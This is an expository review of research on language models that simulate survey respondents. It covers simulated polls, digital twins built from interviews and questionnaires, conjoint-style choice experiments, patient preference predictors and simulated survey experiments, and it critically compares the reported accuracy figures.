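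The comparison favours real polls, but not by much. With only fourteen races, one or two large misses could account for the gap. The comparison also uses an average of real polls, in which random errors partly cancel. A single real poll would usually be less accurate than that average, so a simulated poll may have been about as accurate as many of the real polls published in those races.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Senate races are easy to predict. Most states vote much as they did last time, and most voters stick to their party. Comparing the simulation with a forecast based only on past results and the national mood would better test what the simulation adds.

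FiftyPlusOne decided not to include simulated polls in its averages. Apart from accuracy, a good statistical reason to exclude them is that if a model draws on published polls, its prediction repeats information already in the average while appearing to be an additional source.

### Simulated polls and cheap polls

Critics judge simulated polls against expensive surveys of randomly selected people. Defenders can reasonably object that few clients are choosing between those two, and that the realistic alternative is often an opt-in poll, whose respondents sign up themselves, usually for a reward.

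Opt-in polls have serious problems of their own. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes respondents who don't try to answer truthfully and only want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Pew tested three ways of screening them out. One of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents. Dimock (2026) points out in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that some bogus respondents are now AI programs, so an opt-in poll may be partly simulated without the pollster's knowledge. Dimock concedes that some opt-in pollsters have decent records, but their methods are often too opaque to tell whether those records come from good modelling or educated guesses.

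Opt-in polls and simulated polls tend to be inaccurate for different groups. Bogus respondents especially distort opt-in estimates for young and Hispanic adults. Smith reports that Pew's digital twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. A campaign would therefore have more reason to distrust the simulation when it wants to know what Republicans think of a new proposal, and the opt-in poll when it is interested in voters under 30.

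A fair comparison would test simulated samples and opt-in polls on the same questions. Pew Research Center (2023) gave one questionnaire to three online panels recruited by random sampling and to three opt-in samples, then measured how accurate each was for all US adults and for the main demographic groups. Adding a simulated sample to that design would show whether it can compete with the opt-in polls it is most likely to replace. The questionnaire would need some questions about recent events, because even a carelessly recruited opt-in sample includes people who have heard the news, while a model may not have been trained on it.

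## Predicting what one particular person will answer

Errors that cancel out in a simulated poll still matter when a researcher wants to predict one particular person's answers. To make these predictions, researchers build a digital twin from what the person has already said about themselves. They test the twin by checking whether its answers to new questions match the person's.

### Building and testing a digital twin

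Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Researchers recruit people and collect material about each of them, usually through long questionnaires or interviews.
2. They choose test questions. The participants answer these too, but the researchers keep those answers out of the prompt.
3. Some weeks later, they ask the same people the test questions again, to see how consistent people are.
4. They put one person's material into a prompt, add the test questions and record the model's answers. They repeat this for every participant.
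5. They pair each of the twin's answers with the person's own answer and score the pairs.
6. They run the test again with less in the prompt, for example only demographics, to see how much the extra material helped.

Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 people for about two hours each. It read out questions from the script of an earlier interview project, transcribed the replies and added follow-up questions. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child, for example, it could ask about favourite trails. The interviews produced an average of 6,500 words per person. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

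The twin is just a prompt that combines role-play with forecasting. Claude Opus 5.5 is told that it is simulating a specific real respondent, given the transcript, and then asked to predict how that person answered up to four questions.

### Twins built from interviews

The table shows how often the model chose the person's exact answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column gives each figure divided by 79.5 per cent, the share of answers people repeated two weeks later.

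| Source of the prediction | Exact matches | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no model | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph in which the person describes themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Five demographic facts, including party and ideology | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The model predicted about 19 more of the 150 answers correctly when given both the interview and the survey answers than when given demographics. The self-written paragraph did not help.

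Other publications often quote lower normalised figures. The first version of the study, from 2024, became known for the claim that its twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a later version, which gives 0.74 for twins based on demographics, 0.83 for those based on interviews and 0.86 for those based on interviews and survey answers. The original analysis used the older model GPT-4o.

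Most of the interview was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Accuracy was 68.7 per cent when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, so it depended mainly on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers had Claude read 200 transcripts and label what each one revealed about the test questions. On average, a transcript stated or implied the answers to 41 per cent of the questions. For instance, someone who mentions years on disability benefits probably has no supervisor at work. The share was 70 per cent for facts and behaviour but only about 25 per cent for political, social and moral attitudes. Survey answers were a better source than interviews for attitudes, which are closer to what researchers usually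 try to predict in preference studies. Where the interviews revealed no answer, they still helped a little, making the twins about 5 percentage points more accurate than the model with only demographics.

The twins' predictions of personality were also more accurate than predictions from demographics. On traits scored from 1 to 5, predictions from demographics were off by 0.65 points on average, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. Predictions from interviews and survey answers together were off by 0.47. The participants' own scores differed by 0.30 between the two rounds.

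In the economic games, the twins did about as well as a prediction of the average choice for everyone. With all choices rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for the average choice. Using participants' own second-round choices as predictions gave an error of 0.21. The interviews offered a basis for inferring only 5.5 per cent of the choices, and Park and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the model's tendency to make the choice that earns the most money. Because the games involved real money, they are closer to measuring revealed preferences than stated ones, so this result is weaker evidence about how well twins predict survey answers.

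Three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They did so after designing the study and collecting the data, but outside researchers can't rebuild the interview twins because the transcripts are private.

### Twins built from questionnaires

Toubia and colleagues created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. In early 2025, a sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three rounds, then answered 88 of them again in a fourth. The four rounds took about two and a half hours per person. Each twin was built from one person's answers about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The test questions came from classic experiments on judgement and from a study in which people decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a stated price.

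The raw accuracy of 0.72 and the normalised accuracy of 0.88 come from these questions. Toubia and colleagues tried twelve combinations of model, prompt and format, including one fine-tuned model, and accuracy stayed between 67.9 and 71.9 per cent.

These results looked promising, but many of the test questions came from famous experiments, and the tests included no comparison with a demographic persona. Peng and colleagues, a team that included four of the six creators of Twin-2K-500, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. A total of 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average.

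The studies covered subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, news and hiring by algorithm. They measured 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 received about 128,000 characters of each person's earlier answers, followed by each new survey in the version that person had seen. The table shows the average results.

| What the prompt contained | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
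|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twins were off by about 1.5 points on average. Giving the model hundreds of a person's earlier answers reduced this error by less than a tenth of a point compared with giving it no personal information. The difference in accuracy between full twins and demographic personas was not statistically significant.

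The earlier answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting who would give higher answers than at predicting the answers themselves. But the correlation was still low, at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between people's height and intelligence. Some of it may not come from information about the person. The prompts with no personal information reached 0.080 because participants saw different versions of some questions, and both people and the model reacted to the differences.

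Other models also did poorly. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. None did better overall than the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0, which had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

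The twins also did badly at predicting averages. For each outcome, the researchers compared the twins' mean answer with the human mean. The typical gap was 0.352 standard deviations. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of 1/n in the same units, so the sample that would be equally precise has

n = 1 ÷ 0.352² ≈ 8

people. Peng and colleagues round this to ten. Even eight is generous, because squaring the average gap gives less weight to large misses than averaging the squared gaps would. Adding more twins wouldn't help, since the error comes from the model and not from having too few twins.

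The twins look better when compared with ordinary statistics. The researchers trained a program that combines many decision trees on some participants' answers to each new question, and had it predict everyone else's. The program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, whereas the twins needed no answers to the new questions. Even with 650 people's answers, the program's correlation stayed below 0.29, so the earlier answers may not contain much information about these outcomes.

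### Why the results look so different

The large gap between a normalised accuracy of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.197 is partly due to the different measures used. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study originally reported correlations across each person's answers to many questions, which are usually much higher than correlations across people.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the latest version of the interview study also reports correlations across people. On the General Social Survey's ordered scales, twins given both interviews and survey answers reached a correlation of 0.64, more than three times the average in the mega-study. The statistic that Park and colleagues used is slightly higher than an ordinary correlation on scales with few points, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap.

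The baseline matters more for Twin-2K-500. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) rescored its twins against a simple baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to each question. By their calculation, the twins were 72.7 per cent accurate and the baseline 75.6 per cent, while people's own retest accuracy was 81.6 per cent. The baseline was also more accurate on the 133 mega-study outcomes they could compare, by 76.9 to 75.8 per cent. The promising result from Twin-2K-500 is therefore compatible with the disappointing one from the mega-study, because in both cases the twins mostly predicted what people in general would say, which raises accuracy but not the correlation across people.

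In the interview study, the best twins pass the same test on attitudes, beating the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points on the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues also compared the twins of 200 participants with the real people and with a model that had no information about anyone. The twins agreed with the person on 73 per cent of answers and with the uninformed model on 64 per cent. In the mega-study, the twins' answers were closer to the uninformed model's than to the person's.

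A better model could account for some of this, since Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1. Nobody has published Claude Opus 5.5's results on the mega-study's questions. But interviews already had a clear advantage over demographics in the earlier versions of the interview study, and the mega-study's twins still did poorly with newer models.

### How close the test questions are to what the twin knows

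The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that the interview study's test questions were much closer to the material in the prompt than the mega-study's were. When Park and colleagues predicted an answer from other survey answers, they removed only the answer to that question. The prompt for predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could therefore include their view of sex between teenagers. For 200 participants, the remaining survey and personality answers stated or implied 55 per cent of the answers the twin had to predict. In the mega-study, a twin might have to predict a person's opinion of hiring algorithms from personality scores and logic puzzles.

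The economic games support this explanation. They involved the same people, interviews and model as the General Social Survey, but little in the interviews and survey answers was relevant to the games. Twins given that material predicted people's choices in the games no more accurately than twins given demographics.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. The twins captured far more of the differences between people on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 questions from the other tasks. People's answers were about equally stable in both sets, so instability doesn't explain the gap. The prompts included each person's party and ideology, which are directly relevant to policies but much less relevant to a puzzle about probabilities. The comparison also can't rule out that the model uses political information better than other information.

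Political questions are not always easier to predict. In the mega-study, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others. One of its studies asked how people viewed someone who donates to both parties, and a respondent's own party does little to predict that view.

Companies that want twins of their customers will rarely have two-hour interviews with them, but many have years of survey answers or purchase records. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether such data is good enough, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. In addition to basic demographics, they took 911 questions from the 2023 round and randomly assigned 728 to the prompt and 183 to the test. Three open models answered the test questions as 500 of the respondents.

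Personal information helped much more here than in the mega-study. For Qwen 3 without reasoning, accuracy was about 0.65 with no personal information, 0.706 with demographics and 0.762 with all the answers in their original question-and-answer form. The correlation across people rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504. Across all 60 combinations of model and method, the best accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590. These two scores are probably a little too high because they are the best of many attempts on the same test questions.

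Splitting one questionnaire at random makes the test easier, because many test questions closely resemble questions in the prompt. The test also mostly covered people's circumstances, such as their jobs, homes and migration history. Only seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. The study is good evidence that old survey data can fill gaps in a customer's record, but it provides little evidence on whether such twins can predict what the customer would prefer.

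Kinzinger and Hartmann found that choosing questions for the prompt at random worked just as well as choosing those on which people's answers varied most, which they had expected to be the most useful. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of questions. This makes sense if the prompt helps when it happens to include something related to the test question, but they did not test that directly.

Ku and colleagues controlled this more carefully in their study of Taiwanese voters. They gave the models 28 of each person's answers and asked them to predict 14 others, each related to at least one question in the prompt. For example, when a model had to predict how much someone cared about the presidential election, the prompt included whether the person had voted and how closely they had followed the campaign.

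Without any training on the survey, the best model predicted 52.1 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 46.6 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. But the model's prompt included the share of the population that gave each answer, which showed which answer was most common. Information about the person therefore added at most about 5.5 percentage points, roughly half of what a random forest gained by training on about 960 other respondents.

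Accuracy was highest on questions where party loyalty largely decides the answer. The three models averaged 67 per cent on which party would best improve welfare and 63 per cent on how well the government had handled COVID-19. They averaged only 23 per cent on where people placed themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China. Exact matches are harder on long scales, but the random forest reached 56 per cent on the same question.

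Ku and colleagues have only weak evidence for their suggestion that safety training may make the models evasive about Taiwan's status. When they removed the models' tendency to refuse requests, accuracy on the question rose from 12 to 19 per cent for Gemma 3 but fell from 28 to 19 per cent for gpt-oss. A model that avoided taking sides should also choose the middle of the scale too often, but two of the three models gave more widely spread answers than real people did.

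### What the twins leave out

Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to work out how much a perfect twin could predict. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + reaction to this question + noise

Suppose people rate jazz 4 out of 7 on average and Ann rates it 7. She might answer most questions half a point higher than other people do, like jazz two points more than that would suggest, and be in an unusually good mood that adds another half point. Her rating is then 4 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7. If she answers again next month, the first three parts will be the same, but the last part, which is noise, will change.

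The last three parts together make up the difference between Ann and the average person. Across all participants, noise accounted for 38.8 per cent of the variance in these differences, general tendencies for 6.4 per cent and reactions to particular questions for 54.8 per cent. A perfect twin could explain everything except the noise, which is 61.2 per cent of the variance, while the actual twins explained 5.3 per cent.

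Ahn and colleagues found similar results in four datasets, with figures between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent. The datasets included the mega-study and the GPT-3 answers that Argyle and colleagues had produced for respondents to an American election survey. The average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four. Ahn and colleagues call such twins "item-mean surrogates" because most of their accuracy comes from predicting the average answer to each item.

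Richer personas improved predictions in the mega-study, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.1 per cent with no personal information to 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full record. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person someone else's predictions, the share fell to almost nothing, so the twins had picked up some real information about individuals. But most of what makes a person's answers distinctive is how they react to particular questions, and the Twin-2K-500 twins recovered only about a tenth of the stable part of those reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent, though researchers want twins for questions the person has never answered.

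None of the four datasets included interviews, and the language models were mostly old or small, so the finding doesn't contradict the better results on the General Social Survey. It does show that a long record of someone's answers is not enough by itself to predict what they will answer.

The twins could be missing so much because the records lack the relevant information or because the models fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues tested this by fitting a regression to the same records, training it on other participants' answers to each question. It explained 15.4 per cent of the variance in Twin-2K-500, compared with the twins' 5.3 per cent, and 9.0 per cent in the mega-study, compared with 4.4 per cent. The records thus contained two to three times as much usable information as the models extracted, although the regression had the advantage of seeing how other people's records related to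 their answers. In Twin-2K-500, the regression still explained only a quarter of the variance that a perfect twin could have explained, so a model that used the records equally well would also miss most of that variance.

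## Predicting choices between described lives, products and treatments

Many of the decisions researchers want to predict are between options with different advantages, such as a cheap laptop and a fast one. To predict these, a model has to accurately estimate how much of one advantage people will give up for another.

### How choices reveal a trade-off

In a choice experiment, researchers describe options by a few attributes, vary the attributes from question to question and ask people to pick one option each time. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis. Most people find it hard to put a value on an attribute, so researchers infer the value from the pattern of choices instead of asking for it.

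Suppose shoppers choose between two toothpastes that are identical except that one contains fluoride and costs more. When it costs $1 more, 73 per cent choose it. When it costs $3 more, 27 per cent do. A common way to describe such choices is the logit model:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × extra price

Here p is the share who choose fluoride, a measures how much fluoride attracts them and b how much each extra dollar puts them off. Since ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1 and ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73) is about −1, a − b = 1 and a − 3b = −1. This gives a = 2 and b = 1, so fluoride is worth

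a ÷ b = 2 ÷ 1 = $2

The model predicts an even split at an extra price of $2, which economists call the willingness to pay. Willingness to accept, the measure used for giving up Facebook, is instead the payment a person would require to give something up. With more attributes, each has its own coefficient, which researchers divide by the price coefficient to get the willingness to pay for that attribute.

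The division also cancels out the effect of careless answers. If a fifth of the shoppers picked at random, the shares would move to 68 and 32 per cent, but a and b would shrink by the same proportion, so fluoride would still be worth $2. Without this cancellation, it would be hard to compare people with language models, which answer far more consistently.

The method assumes that respondents trade one thing for another, and early models sometimes didn't. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Both were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward regardless of size, so its choices couldn't be used to estimate a rate of exchange between reward size and delay. Both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense weakly. Asking the models to explain their choices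 narrowed the gap with people but didn't close it.

### Choosing between two lives

The life-story study by Abdel Haq and colleagues is a much more demanding test. It starts from 28 template stories, half about women and half about men, which a research assistant finished writing by November 2022. One is about Mia, a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

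Each time a story appeared, the researchers drew some of its details at random. The main character's age at death ranged from 60 to 90, and their household income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the job. In a quarter of the pairs, one of the two stories also included a sentence about hardship at work, such as Mia's lack of privacy on the road. The researchers similarly varied the year of death and whether a story included a sentence about good health.

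Americans recruited online in March and April 2025 read six pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair. Many returned for a second round, which repeated one of their earlier pairs. The researchers removed people who had rushed or failed checks for AI use, leaving 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, whom they weighted to resemble US adults. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs before the human results were published, with an instruction to answer as an adult American.

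The table shows how often two choices about the same pair agreed. The percentages can be calculated from the correlations because each story was about equally likely to be chosen.

| Choices compared | Correlation | Same story chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

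GPT-5.4 thus predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. That doesn't require any knowledge of the individual. As with survey answers, always naming the choice of a 70 per cent majority matches a random person more often (0.70) than a second person's choice does (0.58). A model that names it only nine times in ten still does better than the second person:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

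The second person does worse because they choose by their own taste, which is sometimes the minority's.

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how often GPT-5.4 had found the majority preference, in three steps:

1. They measured noise. People's choices four weeks apart had a correlation of 0.49, which is what would result if they chose at random 30 per cent of the time (1 − √0.49 = 0.30).
2. They measured real disagreement. People agreed with one another less than with themselves, so their tastes must differ. With the noise removed, an average of 80 per cent truly preferred one story and 20 per cent the other.
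3. They calculated the correlation that a model would reach if it always found the majority preference, given this noise and disagreement. It was 0.38 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. The actual correlation was 0.33, or 86 per cent of that (before rounding).

With reasoning, the figure was 92 per cent. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the rate without reasoning could plausibly be from 63 to 100 per cent. The calculation also treats choices in the remaining pairs as random, so half of them would match the majority's choice by chance. Including those matches, GPT-5.4's underlying choice would match the majority in about 93 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 96 per cent with it.

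The researchers also compared trade-offs by fitting the same regression to both sets of choices and dividing each coefficient by the one for income. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 responded 1.27 times as strongly as people to income and 1.84 times as strongly to a longer life. Dividing 1.84 by 1.27 gives 1.45, so its choices overvalued longevity relative to income by about 45 per cent. By the same calculation, they undervalued avoiding hardship at work by about a third.

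The finding that GPT-5.4's valuations came within 50 per cent of the human ones rests on these two gaps. Neither gap is statistically significant, partly because the estimates are imprecise. For longevity, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 per cent below the human value to 91 per cent above it.

The results for the templates themselves are more impressive. The researchers estimated how much income would compensate for everything else in a story, such as the family, the career and the cause of death. Across the 28 templates, the model's values explained 84 per cent of the variation in the human ones. The slope between them was 1.00, so differences between templates were about as large in the model's values as in the human ones. With reasoning, the figures were 58 per cent and 1.28.

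Valuations from other OpenAI models varied so much that a researcher without human choices for comparison could not have told which model to rely on. For longevity, they ranged from 72 per cent too low, for GPT-4o mini, to 126 per cent too high, for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The older GPT-4o was only 5 per cent off. The reasoning model o3 had the highest estimated rate of finding the majority preference, at 97 per cent, but it greatly exaggerated the differences between templates.

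Abdel Haq and colleagues also tried to personalize the predictions by giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then adding the person's attitudes to matters such as risk, money and a long life. The model changed many of its choices, but its accuracy hardly improved. With all the details, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model didn't use reasoning and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it did. This fits the results for digital twins, most of whose accuracy also came from predicting what people in general would answer.

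The researchers say they cannot show whether a model reveals particular individuals' preferences. Their evidence covers only adult Americans and the attributes in these stories. They also can't rule out that GPT-5.4 reproduces the biases in people's answers along with their preferences. They recommend using such models to complement surveys, for example to find out which attributes are worth varying before paying for respondents.

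### What people will pay for products

Horton and colleagues argued early for using simulated economic subjects, which they called *Homo silicus* after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. Their models responded to classic experiments much as economists would expect, but a company setting a price needs more precise predictions. In the Colgate-Palmolive study, simulated consumers rated one product at a time. Such ratings help to rank products but don't measure how much consumers would pay for any feature.

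Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, directly compared the dollar values that models and real consumers put on product features. They told OpenAI models to answer as a randomly selected shopper who could buy one of two products or neither, and repeated each question dozens of times. In a pilot, the coefficients were 1.647 for fluoride in toothpaste and −0.484 for each dollar of price, so fluoride was worth 1.647 ÷ 0.484, or $3.40. An earlier survey of real consumers by Fong and colleagues found $3.27. For deodorant without aluminium, the model's figure was $0.91 and consumers' was $1.97.

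GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people less well in larger studies. Brand and colleagues ran five new surveys on toothpaste, laptops and tablets, each with about 300 Americans who made twelve choices. People's choices implied that fluoride was worth $2.60 to them, while the model's choices implied a value of $8.20. The model's figure had been $4.42 when the toothpastes differed only in brand, price and fluoride content. The researchers think adding flavours caused much of the increase, although it made little difference to people. The model also preferred Microsoft's laptop to Apple's MacBook, while people preferred the MacBook.

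Predictions were particularly poor for new features, which are what companies most want to test. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers implied a positive value for toothpaste that tasted of pancake or cucumber. People disliked both, and would have needed a discount of about $7 to accept pancake instead of mint. The model's answers also implied a value of about $1,074 for a laptop's built-in projector, roughly three times the human figure. Brand and colleagues suspect that its answers favoured new products too much. When the new flavours weren't offered, it more often chose to buy nothing.

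They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on people's choices from the surveys without the new features. This made its values for pancake and cucumber negative, though pancake came out at −$2.40, and brought its value for the projector close to the human one. The improvement didn't carry over to other products. Fine-tuning on laptop choices made the values for a tablet's brand, storage and memory less accurate.

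A newer model may not need fine-tuning for every feature. GPT-4o valued the projector at about $333 without it, close to people's valuation. But results varied widely when several models took the same laptop survey. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, greatly overvalued the MacBook.

The models did worst on differences between groups of customers. People with incomes under $50,000 would pay $17.80 for each extra gigabyte of memory, and those with incomes over $150,000 would pay $19.40. With these incomes in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures were −$4.40 and $99.60. The second figure is meaningless as a willingness to pay, because the calculation assumes that higher prices put people off, and with the high income in the prompt they made the model more likely to buy. The model also declined to buy 95 per cent of the time with the low income and 34 per cent with the high income, compared with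 49 and 47 per cent among people.

Fine-tuning replaced these exaggerated differences with almost none. Women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for the Microsoft laptop, while men would pay $50 less. The fine-tuned model predicted that women would pay $57 more and men $45 more.

In October 2025, the paper's abstract described the estimates as realistic and comparable to those from human studies. In the April 2026 revision, Brand and colleagues instead call them "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommend language models as a supplement to human surveys. They find fine-tuning most reliable when a company already has survey data on the same kind of product and the same population.

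### Choosing treatment for patients who cannot answer

Researchers ask relatives and other surrogates to predict what patients say they would want in a hypothetical illness. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time across 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates in total. Surrogates whom patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent and includes some studies in which discussion helped.

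Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a simple rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. The rule reflects what surveys show most Americans want and uses nothing about the individual patient. On the scenarios where the researchers could test both, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both scores were high, probably because these scenarios were easier than most.

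Surrogates who knew the patient did no better than guessing that each patient wanted what most people want, although the two methods may have been right about different patients. For example, one relative may know that a patient wants treatment most people would refuse, while another relative misjudges a patient whose wishes are typical.

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor in 2024 to account for such unusual patients. They would fine-tune a language model on a patient's emails, health records, transcribed conversations with doctors or answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Developers could give medical material more weight by training on it more often. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how involved they would want relatives to be in the decision.

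Critics doubt that such a model would learn enough about the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warn that it could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. The results for digital twins and life stories suggest the problem is more serious, because in both cases models that had personal information still relied mostly on what people in general prefer.

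Earp and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they cite an accuracy of about 85 per cent for the twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews. They suggest that similar accuracy for medical choices would far exceed that of most surrogates. But the 85 per cent is a normalised score, and the latest version of the study gives a raw figure of 69 per cent. The raw figure can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68 per cent either, because many of the survey questions had more than two options.

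Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If a patient's records contain evidence of what they wanted, doctors and relatives can read it themselves, in context. If the records contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. An example from Earp and colleagues illustrates the first case. They imagine a predictor that cites an email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, but the prediction adds little once somebody has found that email.

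The dilemma is weaker when evidence is informative only in large amounts. Several dozen choices between two treatments can show how much discomfort a patient would accept for another year of life, though a single choice shows little. Earp and colleagues suggest collecting such choices through a game on a phone or in a waiting room.

Other critics question whether an accurate prediction is enough. Starke and Jox argue that respecting patients' autonomy also requires understanding their reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* objects that people misjudge their own futures. Many who say they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury later find life with one better than they expected,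 and an accurate predictor would repeat their mistake. Patients also change their minds, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

Earp and colleagues point out that relatives and written advance directives face the same problems. They also say a predictor should aim for the choice that fits a patient's deeper values, and so disregard a refusal that came only from a fear of needles. This answers part of the objection but makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers can check a predicted answer against what a person says but have no such record of the person's deeper values.

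One practical objection concerns privacy. Another is that relatives might feel bound to follow the model's answer even when they disagree with it. Earp and colleagues would seek patients' permission in advance, run the model on local computers and leave the final decision with people. Critics also argue that the money would be better spent on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write one.

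Few tests of language models on this task have been published. The system that reached 70.6 per cent, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), doesn't use a language model. Starke and Jox, the critics of the language-model proposal, helped develop this system, which used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. All three versions, including one that used only demographics, were more accurate than the people's own partners. How much the best version's 70.6 per cent reflects knowledge of the individual depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If two-thirds did, predicting "yes" for everyone would score 67 per cent.

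Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted 20 others with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, accuracy was 53 per cent with five example choices and 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer, so the result may not hold for real patients.

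A language model may also be the wrong tool for learning from a set of choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions, but a small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted them correctly 76 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the task.

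The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were and whether participants answered before seeing the system's suggestion. On easy scenarios, the rule from 2007 was right 78.5 per cent of the time without using any information about the patient.

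## Predicting how a change in the situation changes the answers

Choice experiments vary several attributes at once to find out which trade-offs people will make. Often a researcher only wants to know how people's answers change when one thing about the situation changes, such as the wording of a vaccination message. That change in the average answer is called the treatment effect.

### How to simulate an experiment

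Researchers simulate a survey experiment in four steps:

1. They write a prompt for each version of the situation, identical except for the detail under study.
2. The model answers both prompts under many personas that resemble the people in the experiment.
3. They average the answers to each version and subtract one average from the other.
4. They compare this difference with the treatment effect measured in people.

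People remember a message they have just read, so each participant usually sees only one version of the message, chosen at random. A model can answer both versions as the same persona in separate sessions, so differences between personas don't add noise to the comparison.

In the snow-shovel example, a simulation that overestimated objections by 20 percentage points at both prices still got the treatment effect exactly right. More generally, if

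simulated average = c + k × human average

for both versions, then

simulated effect = k × human effect

Subtraction removes the constant bias c, such as a tendency to give agreeable answers to everything. A model can therefore predict experiments well even if it is useless for estimating how people would answer a single version. But subtraction doesn't remove k, which stretches or shrinks every difference. It also fails when the bias differs between versions. For example, if the simulated people already give one version the highest possible rating, the other version can't raise their answers.

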